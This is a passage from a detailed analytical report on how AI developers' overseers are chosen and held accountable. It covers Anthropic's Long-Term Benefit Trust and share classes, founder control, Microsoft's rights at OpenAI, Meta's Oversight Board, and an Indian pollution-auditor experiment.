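But he also runs Novartis and is unlikely to have the 15 to 20 hours a week set out in the Harrow specification. Neither man had been on the board for a full year. They would have to rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain what a test had measured and what it might have missed. The committee has only two members, so there is no majority if they disagree, and if one recuses himself, the other decides alone.

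The trustees can put someone on the board but usually cannot assign that person to this safety committee, because the full board normally fills its own committees. They can ask the other directors to make the assignment, or they can remove a committee member from the board.

If the trustees gave Kreps's empty seat to an experienced safety researcher and the board then added that person to the committee, the committee would gain a specialist and a third vote. The trust would also need to fill its own vacancy with a safety researcher, since one expert among the directors does not help the trustees judge the next candidate.

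### Published and unpublished rules

The outline of the trust has been public since 2023. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it exists to serve a stated aim rather than named people. Its aim, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The length of trustees' terms, the ban on equity and the rule that trustees elect new trustees are also public.

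In early October 2026, two documents that could change how these rules work were still private, according to loops. One was the trust agreement, which governs the trust and may contain further rules about choosing trustees. The other was a voting agreement that the trust appears to have signed, and loops raised the possibility that it requires the trust to choose directors in a particular way, for example from people with certain qualifications. The law does not require the trust to make its own public filings.

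Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October and filed an amended version on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, according to the amended prospectus, the trust is meant to have five independent trustees. The original filing uses similarly careful wording about independence, describing how Anthropic intends the trust to operate. A statement of intention is weaker than a rule that a trustee could enforce in court.

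Companies usually attach important agreements to a registration statement as exhibits, so that is the place to look for the full texts. Someone assessing this trust, or a similar one, should check the documents for answers to these questions:

- How many votes does a new trustee need, and does an empty seat count towards the total?
- Can trustees serve any number of terms?
- Who can remove a trustee before the term ends, and for what reasons?
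- What must the trustees ask the company before they choose someone, and can it object?
- Who sets the trustees' pay?
- How soon can a former trustee work for the company?

### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

The question about later jobs arose in practice in August 2026, when Cuéllar, a trustee since January, stepped down to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and government relations. Anthropic said that the trust would choose his successor "under its normal process". Its announcement did not mention a waiting period between the two jobs or say when he and the company had begun to discuss the new one.

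The existing independence rules do not cover a trustee's prospect of a later job at the company. The ban on equity applies only while someone is a trustee, and it does not stop a trustee from hoping for a well-paid job. Nasdaq's three-year look-back does not apply to Cuéllar's case either, because he was never a director and he went from overseeing the company to working for it.

During Cuéllar's seven months on the trust, Narasimhan joined the board, Kreps left it, and the trustees elected Bernanke. If Cuéllar and Anthropic began discussing a job in late July, the talks had little time to affect his decisions as a trustee. If they began in April, he may have been evaluating board candidates while Anthropic was considering hiring him.

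No public evidence suggests that he treated the company gently, and he does not seem to have joined the trust in the hope of being hired. According to CIOL, in January he was planning to leave the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institute, in July and return to Stanford University to run two programmes there. He left the trust when he accepted the new job.

The effect on other trustees could be greater than the effect on him. They now know that the company sometimes hires trustees into senior positions, and a trustee who wants such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with management. This may matter less to Bernanke, who is in his seventies and has already run the Federal Reserve, than to a trustee in mid-career.

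Different cooling-off rules would have changed the outcome in different ways:

| Rule | Effect on Cuéllar's move |
|---|---|
| No equity during service | He could take the job as soon as he left the trust. |
| Disclosure and recusal when job talks begin | He could still start in August 2026, but he would have stopped voting as a trustee once the talks began. |
| One-year gap after service | He could start in August 2027. |
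| Two-year gap, as in the Harrow specification | He could start in August 2028. |

A two-year gap between leaving the trust and joining the company gives the most protection, but it would make recruitment harder for a trust that already struggles to fill its seats. A one-year gap with early disclosure would be a fair compromise for Anthropic. Few companies will keep a senior job open for a year, so the rule would discourage most trustees from looking for one while they serve. Whenever a trustee goes to work for the company, the trust should also publish the date when talks about the job began.

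Whichever rule a company adopts, someone other than management should decide on exceptions. Anthropic had good reasons to want Cuéllar, who had been a judge, advised three presidential administrations and helped lead a California working group on frontier AI. But companies usually have good reasons to want the people they choose. If Harrow's chief executive could waive the cooling-off period for outstanding candidates, he would probably waive it for everyone he wanted to hire.

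### Whom the trustees answer to

Anthropic begins its case for the trust with the people who have no say in an ordinary company. Stockholders can elect and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares, so directors have strong reasons to protect stockholders' money. Customers and suppliers can negotiate a better deal or go elsewhere. The public can do neither, even though a dangerous AI system could harm people who have never dealt with the company.

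Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation solves only part of this problem, because the public cannot enforce the directors' duty to consider its interests. So Anthropic created a stockholder with no financial stake and gave it control of most board seats. It expected the trustees to leave everyday business alone and focus on rare matters with very large consequences, such as whether the company's leaders have enough incentive to check a model for catastrophic risks before racing competitors to market.

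This is a good argument for keeping investors from choosing the trustees, but it isn't a reason for the trustees to choose one another. The public, whose interests they protect, cannot vote them out, and no one else elects them.

The trust's legal form adds to the difficulty. In a family trust, a beneficiary can usually sue a trustee who wastes the money. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else needs the right to enforce it. If only the company or its stockholders have that right, the trustees answer to the people they are supposed to oversee. By contrast, two state attorneys general can take the OpenAI Foundation to court.

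No obvious electorate would do better. A public vote on trustees would be expensive, and most voters would know very little about the candidates. If politicians made the appointments, they could pressure trustees as Trump has pressured Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve. In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend the arrangement to others.

The trustees could accept more accountability without giving up their right to choose. They could publish a yearly report explaining why they picked each new trustee and director, what the company said when they consulted it, and why any seat had been empty for more than three months. The report would give journalists, employees and regulators something specific to challenge. It would also show whether the trustees had considered any safety researchers for Kreps's seat.

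For now, the clearest outside check on the trustees comes from people with a financial interest in Anthropic. Large enough majorities of stockholders can change the trust's powers without its consent, and Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

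## Seats and votes held by founders and investors

Founders and investors get most of their power over a board from the terms of their shares. Anthropic's trustees can choose most of the directors only as long as the shareholders cannot take that right away, so the founders' votes matter even for seats the founders don't fill.

### How shares turn into seats

In the simplest company, every share carries one vote, and whoever owns most of the shares can choose the whole board. Companies often agree to different rules when they need money.

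A company can reserve a board seat for the holders of one class of shares. Harrow AI might sell preferred stock, which comes with extra rights, to a venture capital fund and let the holders of that stock elect one of its five directors. The fund could fill the seat even if it owned only 8% of the company. Anthropic had a seat like this before its stock market listing. According to loops, preferred stockholders elected Yasmin Razavi, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the trust had the other four seats.

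Founders more often ask for supervoting stock, which carries extra votes per share. Suppose Harrow has 10 million shares and its founder owns 1 million of them, each with ten votes. She has 10 million of the 19 million votes, or 53%, with a tenth of the shares. If Harrow then sells 5 million new ordinary shares, she drops to 42% of the votes and loses control.

An investor can also negotiate a veto over certain actions, such as selling the business. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation required some decisions to be approved by either the investors' director or 61% of the board. On a seven-member board, 61% means five directors, so the trust's four appointees could not have made those decisions alone. The list of decisions was in an unpublished agreement. The certificate in force in early October 2026 no longer contained this rule.

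An investor without a director on the board may settle for a non-voting observer, who hears the company's plans early and can argue about them. An investor with no formal rights can still threaten to stay out of the next funding round. A company that needs the money may give way, and outsiders may never learn of the threat.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its public offering had closed, one day after its shares began trading on Nasdaq. In its registration statement, the company planned to issue the founders' special share just before closing and authorise the employees' voting stock at closing. A new certificate should therefore have replaced the one loops described. The announcement does not mention the certificate, but readers can confirm this by requesting a copy from Delaware's Division of Corporations.

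| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
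| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |

The founders' single Class F share gives them a majority of the votes in elections for the three directors the trust doesn't choose. They can't use it to elect or remove the four directors the trust chooses. The investors' reserved seat seems to have ended with the listing, because the general vote now covers every seat outside the trust's control.

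Class F also gives the founders a majority on shareholder proposals. Each founder also holds 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express, which brings the seven founders' total to about 61%. If they opposed a proposal to publish the safety committee's decisions, it would get at most about 39% of the votes.

Unlike the Harrow founder's shares, Class F keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. It also lets the founders part with their own shares without losing control. Each founder planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth about $280 million at the final price of $83. Existing holders sold exactly seven times that number of shares.

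Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that an Anthropic founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80%, which at most companies would eventually lead to their losing control.

Dario Amodei has also kept the votes on 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money for charitable gifts). He votes them through irrevocable proxies, which are permanent rights to vote someone else's shares. The shares make up less than 0.1% of the Class A stock, too few to decide a vote on their own.

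### How seven founders cast one vote

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

According to Lichtenberg, if most of the founders cannot agree, the company counts the Class F votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Public shareholders can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked.

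Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, needs three allies, so he has less freedom than a chief executive who controls the votes alone. But the seven founders are unlikely to act as strangers would. They left OpenAI in 2020, and some had known one another for years before that, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Two are siblings, and all seven work at Anthropic, so Amodei runs the company that employs the people who could outvote him.

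It is unclear whether he could remove a colleague from Founder LLC by dismissing them from the company. Financial Express reports that each "continuing" founder has a vote, which suggests that membership can end. The founders' agreement should explain how. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic included the agreement among the 33 exhibits to its registration statement.

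### What happens when the founders leave

Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in the LLC for 90 consecutive days. Until then, it keeps all its votes. If three founders remained and the same majority rule applied, two of them, possibly Dario and Daniela Amodei, would control 50.1% of the general vote.

A company copying this design could reduce the founders' votes each time one of them leaves. It could also set an end date, perhaps ten years after the listing, and let the other shareholders vote on an extension. Founders would dislike both rules, but their agreement is easier to get before a listing than after.

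Once no Class F stock remains, Class A stockholders will elect the three directors outside the trust's control. The board will also switch to three staggered groups, which would normally slow down a hostile buyer. The switch will add little protection while the trust has four seats, because even someone who bought every Class A share could not win a majority of the board.

The staggered terms would matter more if the trust lost its stock too. With seven directors in groups of two, two and three, a buyer would need two annual elections to win a majority of four seats. The Standard reports that Anthropic has planned for this possibility. Even if the Class T stock went to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But those provisions leave directors a lot of discretion, and the new holder could choose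 the directors who interpret them.

### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz listed his main conclusions from the filing, including that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but he gave no percentage in that list. Three weeks earlier, loops had found no clause in the certificate that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes.

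Both writers could be right, because shareholders might act through the company's certificate or through the trust agreement. Delaware law normally requires three approvals to change a certificate in a way that harms one class of stock:

- The board proposes the change.
- A majority of the voting stock approves it.
- The class that would be harmed approves it in a separate vote.

The founders have the general votes needed to strip the trust of its powers by this route. But the trust elects most of the board and owns all the Class T stock, so the founders and employees cannot do it without the trust's help.

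The rule letting stockholders change the trust's powers without its consent is more likely to be in the trust agreement. The certificate had no such rule, so loops inferred that it must be in the agreement, which is now among the exhibits Rijo lists.

Whether the founders need anyone else's votes depends on the majority the agreement requires. The percentages below are examples, not terms from the agreement, and assume the agreement counts general votes.

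| Majority required | Founders' votes | Extra votes the founders would need |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | About 61% | None |
| Two-thirds | About 61% | About 5 percentage points |
| 75% | About 61% | About 14 percentage points |
| 85% | About 61% | About 24 percentage points |

If a simple majority of general votes were enough, the founders would not need the employees, and Mowshowitz would have had no reason to mention them. His reading makes more sense if the agreement requires a larger majority or a separate vote by employees. Class E would suit a separate vote, since it gives employees votes only on limited matters. This is an inference, and the claim is plausible but has not been checked against the text of the agreement.

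Assessing the trust requires knowing the exact percentage, which classes vote, and whether the trustees get notice. Notice might matter as much as the percentage, because with 30 days' warning the trustees could replace directors or make their case to the public before they lost their powers.

An employee vote could protect the trust, because the founders would have to persuade staff who may have joined for the mission. But employees depend on the founders for their jobs, and many have a financial interest in the company's success. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees also lose their Class E stock if they join a rival, Rijo reports, so a safety researcher who left for another developer in protest would lose her vote.

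Shareholders could influence the trustees without holding a vote. If the trustees expected the founders and employees to remove their powers in response to a long delay to a model, they might choose directors who were unlikely to order one.

### The controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq's exemption from the rule on independent nominating committees makes sense for an ordinary subsidiary, because independent directors on a nominating committee can do little to stop a parent company from choosing the whole board if it has the power to do so.

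The trust, which is meant to be independent of management, can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. That power qualifies the company to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She also chairs the board and has one of the seven votes in Founder LLC. She can help nominate a candidate for one of the three general seats and then help cast the votes that elect that candidate.

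Her place on the nominating committee probably makes little difference to those three seats, because the founders' votes would decide them anyway. It could matter more for the safety and risk committee, because nominating committees commonly recommend which directors serve on the board's other committees. If Anthropic's does, an executive has a say in which directors check the executives' decisions.

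The exemption permits this arrangement but doesn't require it. Anthropic could keep Amodei on the nominating committee for her knowledge of the company and still have only independent directors recommend members of the safety and risk committee. The trustees could ask for this, since they appoint most of the board.

The tie-breaking rule is another reason to fill the trust's empty seat. Under the certificate that loops described, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties on the board unless he has a conflict of interest. With Jay Kreps's seat vacant, Amodei would decide a 3–3 split between the trust's directors and the others. He presumably could not break a tie over his own dismissal but might be able to break one over a model's release.

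### Investors who can apply pressure without votes

Anthropic has limited its business partners' voting power. During the public offering, it sold $26.0 billion of Class N stock to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Those shares carry no general voting rights, but they normally convert to voting Class A stock if an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%.

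But some of the same companies supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, and some lend it money. Broadcom has committed to lend up to $42 billion, through notes, to cover an Anthropic subsidiary's rent for chips. The interest rate is normally 9%, but 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public version of the contract.

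Suppose Harrow had a similar deal, and its directors were considering delaying a model for six months. They might expect revenue to fall below the target and the investor to withhold money Harrow needed for computers. That expectation could discourage the delay even if the investor made no threats and attended no meetings. Before signing the deal, Harrow could ask for a clause that extends the deadline whenever the safety council delays a release. If the investor refused, the directors would at least know that a safety delay could put their funding at risk.

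Anthropic bars its trustees, but not the directors they choose, from holding equity. Reed Hastings, whom the trust elected, has 9,410 share units, worth about $780,000 at the offering price. A donor-advised fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock. Financial Express also reported a proposed $3 million purchase by Chris Liddell, a member of the safety and risk committee. Harrow's seat specification would forbid such a holding.

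### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI without getting a vote on the nonprofit's board. It received a non-voting observer seat after the crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the commercial company, far short of the two-thirds vote shareholders need to remove a director.

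OpenAI and Microsoft also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. In 2023 OpenAI said the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability. This gave Microsoft, as an investor, a direct part in safety decisions, but Microsoft also wanted OpenAI's models for its own products. OpenAI did not explain in that description how the companies chose the board's members.

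Microsoft apparently bypassed the joint safety board at least once, despite having a seat on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then acknowledged running small tests without a prior review.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Previously, OpenAI's board could decide alone whether the company had built it. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and revenue were to last until the panel confirmed the claim, so Microsoft could gain from a late confirmation and OpenAI from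 an early one.

The announcement did not specify who would choose the experts, how many there would be or what would disqualify them. Without those details, the word "independent" means very little. Each company would have a reason to prefer experts who shared its view of what counts as AGI. Even if the two agreed on people who understood the technology, those people could depend on one of the companies for research funding. The companies can also renegotiate their contract, so anyone relying on the panel would need to check the latest terms first.

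### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, so he can elect every director by himself. Meta's Oversight Board does not limit this power, because it has no say in who runs the company.

Elon Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. The Straits Times contrasted SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan to divide power among seven people. Neither Meta nor SpaceX has anything like Anthropic's Class T stock, so outside shareholders who objected to a model's release could not rely on an independent body to change the board.

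The votes held by Meta's founder, Zuckerberg, also let the company ignore shareholders' proposals on children's safety, however many other investors supported them. Meta resisted these shareholders at its annual meetings for years, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve claims over the issue. Nobody can be sure that the proposals would have prevented the harm.

### Protecting the mission or protecting the founders

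Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Without Class F, they would have little more than a fifth of the general vote after the offering, and outside investors could elect the three general directors. Those investors might want Anthropic to release a model before a rival does, or support a sale to a buyer who planned to cut the testing budget. With Class F, the founders could block such a sale even if nearly every other shareholder supported it.

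Investors have not generally suffered from this sort of control. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap may exist because founders of promising companies can demand better terms. Share returns also don't measure whether a company manages dangerous technology well.

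The argument for founder control assumes that the founders will resist commercial pressure better than other shareholders. They may, but they are also among Anthropic's largest individual investors. At the offering price, each founder's remaining holding was worth roughly $20 billion. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, each would lose about $2 billion on paper, or $400 million after giving away 80% of the shares. They might accept that loss for safety, but a trustee with no financial stake would not face it.

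The founders' judgement could also be wrong even if money had no effect on it. They might honestly believe that a risky release is justified because Anthropic must stay ahead of less careful companies. Investors might share this belief or not care, and employees might find it hard to challenge. Someone outside these groups therefore needs enough power to stop the founders.

A company can protect its mission from investors without giving founders power over their overseers. Harrow's founders could keep 50.1% of the votes on mergers, new shares and ordinary board seats, and its certificate could bar them from using those votes to weaken the safety council. Changing the council could require the council's own consent, or a court's approval if its members had stopped doing their job. The founders could still reject a hostile buyer, but they could not abolish the council for delaying a model.

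## Outside nomination and joint selection

Even if founders cannot abolish a safety council, someone still has to choose its members. A company can give part of that job to outsiders by letting them propose candidates, choose among them, or both.

### Five ways to involve other people

In an open call, the council publishes a description of the seat, the eligibility rules and a closing date, and anyone may apply or recommend someone. This can turn up good candidates whom no executive has met. It also draws many unsuitable applications, so the people who cut 400 names to a shortlist of ten have most of the power over the selection. Harrow could give the shortlisting to sitting council members and publish how many candidates passed each stage.

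A company can also ask universities or professional bodies to nominate board members. If a bar association names one lawyer and Harrow has to accept her, the association is choosing the member. But if it names three, Harrow can choose the one least likely to cause trouble. Some organisations will refuse to take part, as most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon approached did.

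In joint selection, the company and the sitting members must agree on a candidate. Each side can block the other's friends, but they may also settle on someone bland. Parties to a commercial arbitration often avoid deadlock by working from a shared list. Someone other than Harrow should write the list. Suppose it has nine names. Harrow and its council each strike out three and rank the rest, and the remaining candidate with the best combined ranking gets the seat. At least three names always remain, so neither side can leave the seat empty by refusing everyone.

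Employees could elect a member by secret ballot. They often know which tests the company skipped, and a colleague on the council would know whom to ask. But they may side with management, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. If all 3,000 of Harrow's employees vote and only 150 work on safety, the sales department could decide the result. An elected employee would also need protection from dismissal. Alternatively, employees could elect someone from outside the company.

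The last method is a random draw from a pool of qualified people, so nobody can promise a seat to a friend or threaten to withhold one from a critic. Suppose the pool has 30 people, six of them close to Harrow's management, and the draw fills five seats. The chance that people close to management get a majority is about 4%. If Harrow controls who enters the pool and fills 15 of the 30 places with people close to management, the chance rises to 50%, even though the draw is fair.

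A draw can also produce five lawyers and no one who understands safety tests. Harrow could prevent this by holding separate draws for technical and other seats.

### How Facebook chose the first Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which judges posts rather than AI models, has used several of these methods. Its rules are unusually detailed and mostly public.

Facebook (now Meta) first proposed, in its *Draft Charter* (2019), that the board would choose its own later members but the company could remove a member who violated the terms of their appointment. Facebook then consulted the public, and its *Capturing Feedback* (2019) records that people wanted clearer rules on removal. The final charter gave the power of removal to trustees and barred them from removing a member because of the member's decisions about content.

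Some of the people consulted also warned that "the board is not a parliament". They thought members should serve all of Facebook's users rather than the organisations they came from. The same applies to a safety council whose members are nominated by universities or professional bodies. A lawyer nominated by a bar association should not have to vote as the association wants.

Harris (2019), in *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process*, described how Facebook would choose and prepare the first members:

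1. Facebook collected names from the people it had consulted, from search firms and through a public recommendations portal that it was setting up with the law firm Baker McKenzie.
2. Another law firm, Jenner & Block, helped to screen for conflicts of interest. These included being a current or former Facebook employee, an employee's spouse or partner, a serving government official or a significant shareholder.
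3. Facebook interviewed the remaining candidates with the search firm Heidrick & Struggles, using a written guide to the criteria.
4. It considered the mix of professions, regions, political views and other characteristics, and whether the group included "constructive critics" of the company.
5. It offered a few people the job of co-chair, and they then helped the company choose everyone else.
6. New members attended training on Facebook's policies.

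Facebook chose four co-chairs. According to Lawfare's *General Documents*, the first 20 members were in place in May 2020, so the co-chairs and the company would have chosen the other 16 together.

The outside firms could catch conflicts of interest, and Facebook could find unfamiliar candidates through the portal, but neither measure took the final decision away from Facebook. The co-chairs shared in the selection and could disagree with Facebook, although Facebook had chosen them. A company copying this procedure could let an outside institution choose two of the four co-chairs.

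### How the board took over the choice

Meta agreed to stop taking part in selection once the first members had finished their three-year terms. In 2023 the Oversight Board announced that, without Meta's involvement, it had renewed the terms of 17 members appointed in 2020. Meta would help choose two more members, and the board would then select all future members itself. The board also decided to operate with 26 members instead of the 40 it had originally expected, because it found that 26 were enough to make timely decisions.

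Meta's influence continued after it withdrew. The 17 renewed members alone filled about two-thirds of the 26 seats. Members may serve for up to nine years, so some of those Meta helped choose could stay until 2029.

Under the current bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), a membership committee with rotating members looks at upcoming vacancies and the regions and skills the board lacks. It reviews names from the public portal, screens and interviews candidates, and gives the full board a list. Candidates who win a majority vote go to the trustees, who have 30 days to appoint or reject them.

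Under the Oversight Board (2023) charter, both Meta and the public can propose candidates. The board could make the public route easier to judge by reporting how many new members came through it.

The trustees automatically approve another term for any member who wants one and has fulfilled their contract. This makes it hard to punish a member for a decision, but it also lets someone who does the minimum stay for nine years.

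Co-chairs have a shorter limit of six years in that role. Carozza and San Martín announced in *Oversight Board Leadership Update* that two of the first co-chairs, Helle Thorning-Schmidt and Michael McConnell, had reached that limit. Both stayed on as ordinary members. The other members selected Khaled Mansour as a co-chair, and the trustees appointed him.

The charter allows 11 to 40 members, and the board can change its size to suit its workload. Its last announced target was 26, but members have left since then, including Evelyn Aswad, a former co-chair. The charter requires membership to be public, and the board's website lists the current members.

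### Who controls the trustees

heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* notes that members of Meta's Oversight Board hold no other posts at the company. But Meta still has a say in who formally appoints them.

Meta funds a trust, which owns a limited liability company (LLC). The LLC employs the board's staff, and it contracts with the board's members and pays them every quarter. Under the charter, the members' pay cannot depend on how they decide cases. The individual trustees automatically serve as managers of the LLC, together with the board's co-chairs.

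| Role | Who chooses | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Board member | The board votes, then the trustees appoint | The trustees, only for breaking the code of conduct |
| Co-chair | The co-chairs and the board select, then the LLC's managers appoint | The managers, on their own or after a two-thirds vote of the board |
| Individual trustee | Meta | Meta in set periods without cause, or a majority of the trustees at any time |

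The bylaws also mention a two-thirds vote of the board for removing a member, but a separate clause lets the trustees remove one on their own. Requiring the LLC's individual managers to get the trustees' consent adds little protection, because the managers and the trustees are the same people.

The Oversight Board (2026) trust agreement provides for three to six individual trustees, plus a corporate trustee that handles the money. An individual trustee's first term lasts two years and later terms last three. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term or early in a renewed term. The published text is garbled here, but a December 2025 amendment seems to have lengthened that early period from six months to twelve. If so, Meta can force a trustee out during 18 of the 36 months of each renewed term.

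Meta can also remove a trustee if someone has formally reported them to law enforcement for gross negligence or certain other serious misconduct, even without a charge or conviction. A company copying the agreement should at least require someone independent to review the evidence first.

Meta cannot dismiss a board member directly, but it could try to have one removed by changing the trustees. It would have to replace them one by one, during the right periods, and hope that the new majority found the member had broken the code of conduct. This would be slow and very visible, and the trustees have a legal duty to serve the trust's purpose. The published rules make this possible, but they are not evidence that Meta has ever done it.

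Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, so they are more independent of the company in this respect. But Meta's structure provides for one kind of vacancy better than the published outline of Anthropic's trust does. If fewer than three trustees remain and Meta doesn't appoint a replacement within 90 days, a remaining trustee can ask a court to appoint one.

Meta also has more control over the board's bylaws than it once promised. Facebook said in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) that the board alone would eventually be able to change them. Under the 2025 bylaws, Meta can amend the articles on its own commitments and on how people submit cases, with the trustees' consent. Two-thirds of the board must approve if Meta wants to remove an authority that those commitments already give the board.

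### The board's money and its record

Facebook gave the trust $130 million at the start, according to Lawfare. Quartz (2026) reported that the board had received more than $280 million from the company by May 2026. The trust agreement does not require Meta to add more when the money runs out.

Meta had considered abandoning its Oversight Board, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, but in May 2026 it agreed to provide another $13 million to keep the board running through 2028. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* notes that in 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. The new sum is less than half of one year's funding at that rate, so the board presumably has savings to draw on or plans to spend much less.

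The members had to work while the company they were judging decided whether to keep paying for that work. A developer could avoid this by promising funding for a rolling five years. Each January it would pay for one more year, and if it stopped, the body would still have four years of funding.

The board has been willing to disagree with Meta. In 2021, its first year of rulings, it overturned the company in 14 of the 20 cases it decided. By May 2026, it had issued more than 200 rulings. The rulings are binding unless carrying them out could break the law, and Meta has seven days to restore or remove the content.

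The board overturned Meta in 14 of 20 cases, but this 70% rate doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong overall, because the board chooses which cases to hear and looks for difficult or important ones. It can also publish a short "summary decision" after Meta has admitted a mistake and reversed itself, so later counts of overturned decisions may include cases in which the two no longer disagreed.

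The board's policy advice is not binding. Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations, according to Social Media Today. This is a good record for an advisory body, although the percentage counts a small change in wording the same as a costly change to how Facebook works.

Meta still makes the biggest decisions without the board. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's US fact-checking programme. Three months later the board said Meta had acted "hastily" and recommended studying the replacement more closely. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) quotes a critic, Penfrat, who thought effective oversight would need a bigger, faster body with the power to make "systemic changes".

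In October 2026, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account, which belongs to a US protest movement, and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches for removing the content. The public criticism came only five months after the funding agreement, so the members did not seem to feel obliged to stay silent in return for the funding.

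A safety council could copy the Oversight Board's selection rules, but it would need different powers. The board may take up to 30 days even for an urgent case, and Meta can act as it likes in the meantime. The delay may do harm, but Meta can still restore a post it wrongly removed, whereas a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its files. A developer should therefore have to wait for the council's decision before releasing a model.

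The board also depends on Meta for much of its evidence, and Meta can refuse a request if it decides the information is not reasonably needed. Such a refusal would be far more serious for a council that had to judge an AI model from its test results than it is for a board reviewing a photograph its members can see for themselves.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Meta's board is a single case, and nobody knows how it would have ruled if Meta had chosen every member. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, gives better evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an overseer, although it involved auditors rather than board members. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

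Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported bad news could lose a customer. Researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half the plants to new rules and left the rest under the old system.

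| | Old system | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed fee |
| Checking | No regular repeat measurements | Independent teams repeated some of the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

The researchers compared the auditors' reports with the independent teams' measurements at the same plants. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

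Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest drop relative to the usual differences between plants. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts.

The researchers chose at random which plants got the new rules, so other differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the results. But they changed several things at once. Most of the improvement may have come from assigning auditors to plants at random, or the auditors may have become honest mainly because someone could catch them. A developer that copied only the random assignment of auditors could not count on the same improvement.

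Pollution is also easier to check than a decision about an AI model, because a second team can measure the same chimney again and compare the readings. Two honest experts can read the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, and a year without incidents after release would not prove either of them right. The experiment is therefore most useful for the parts of oversight that someone can repeat, such as measuring how often a model helps with a cyberattack.

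### Using these methods at an AI developer

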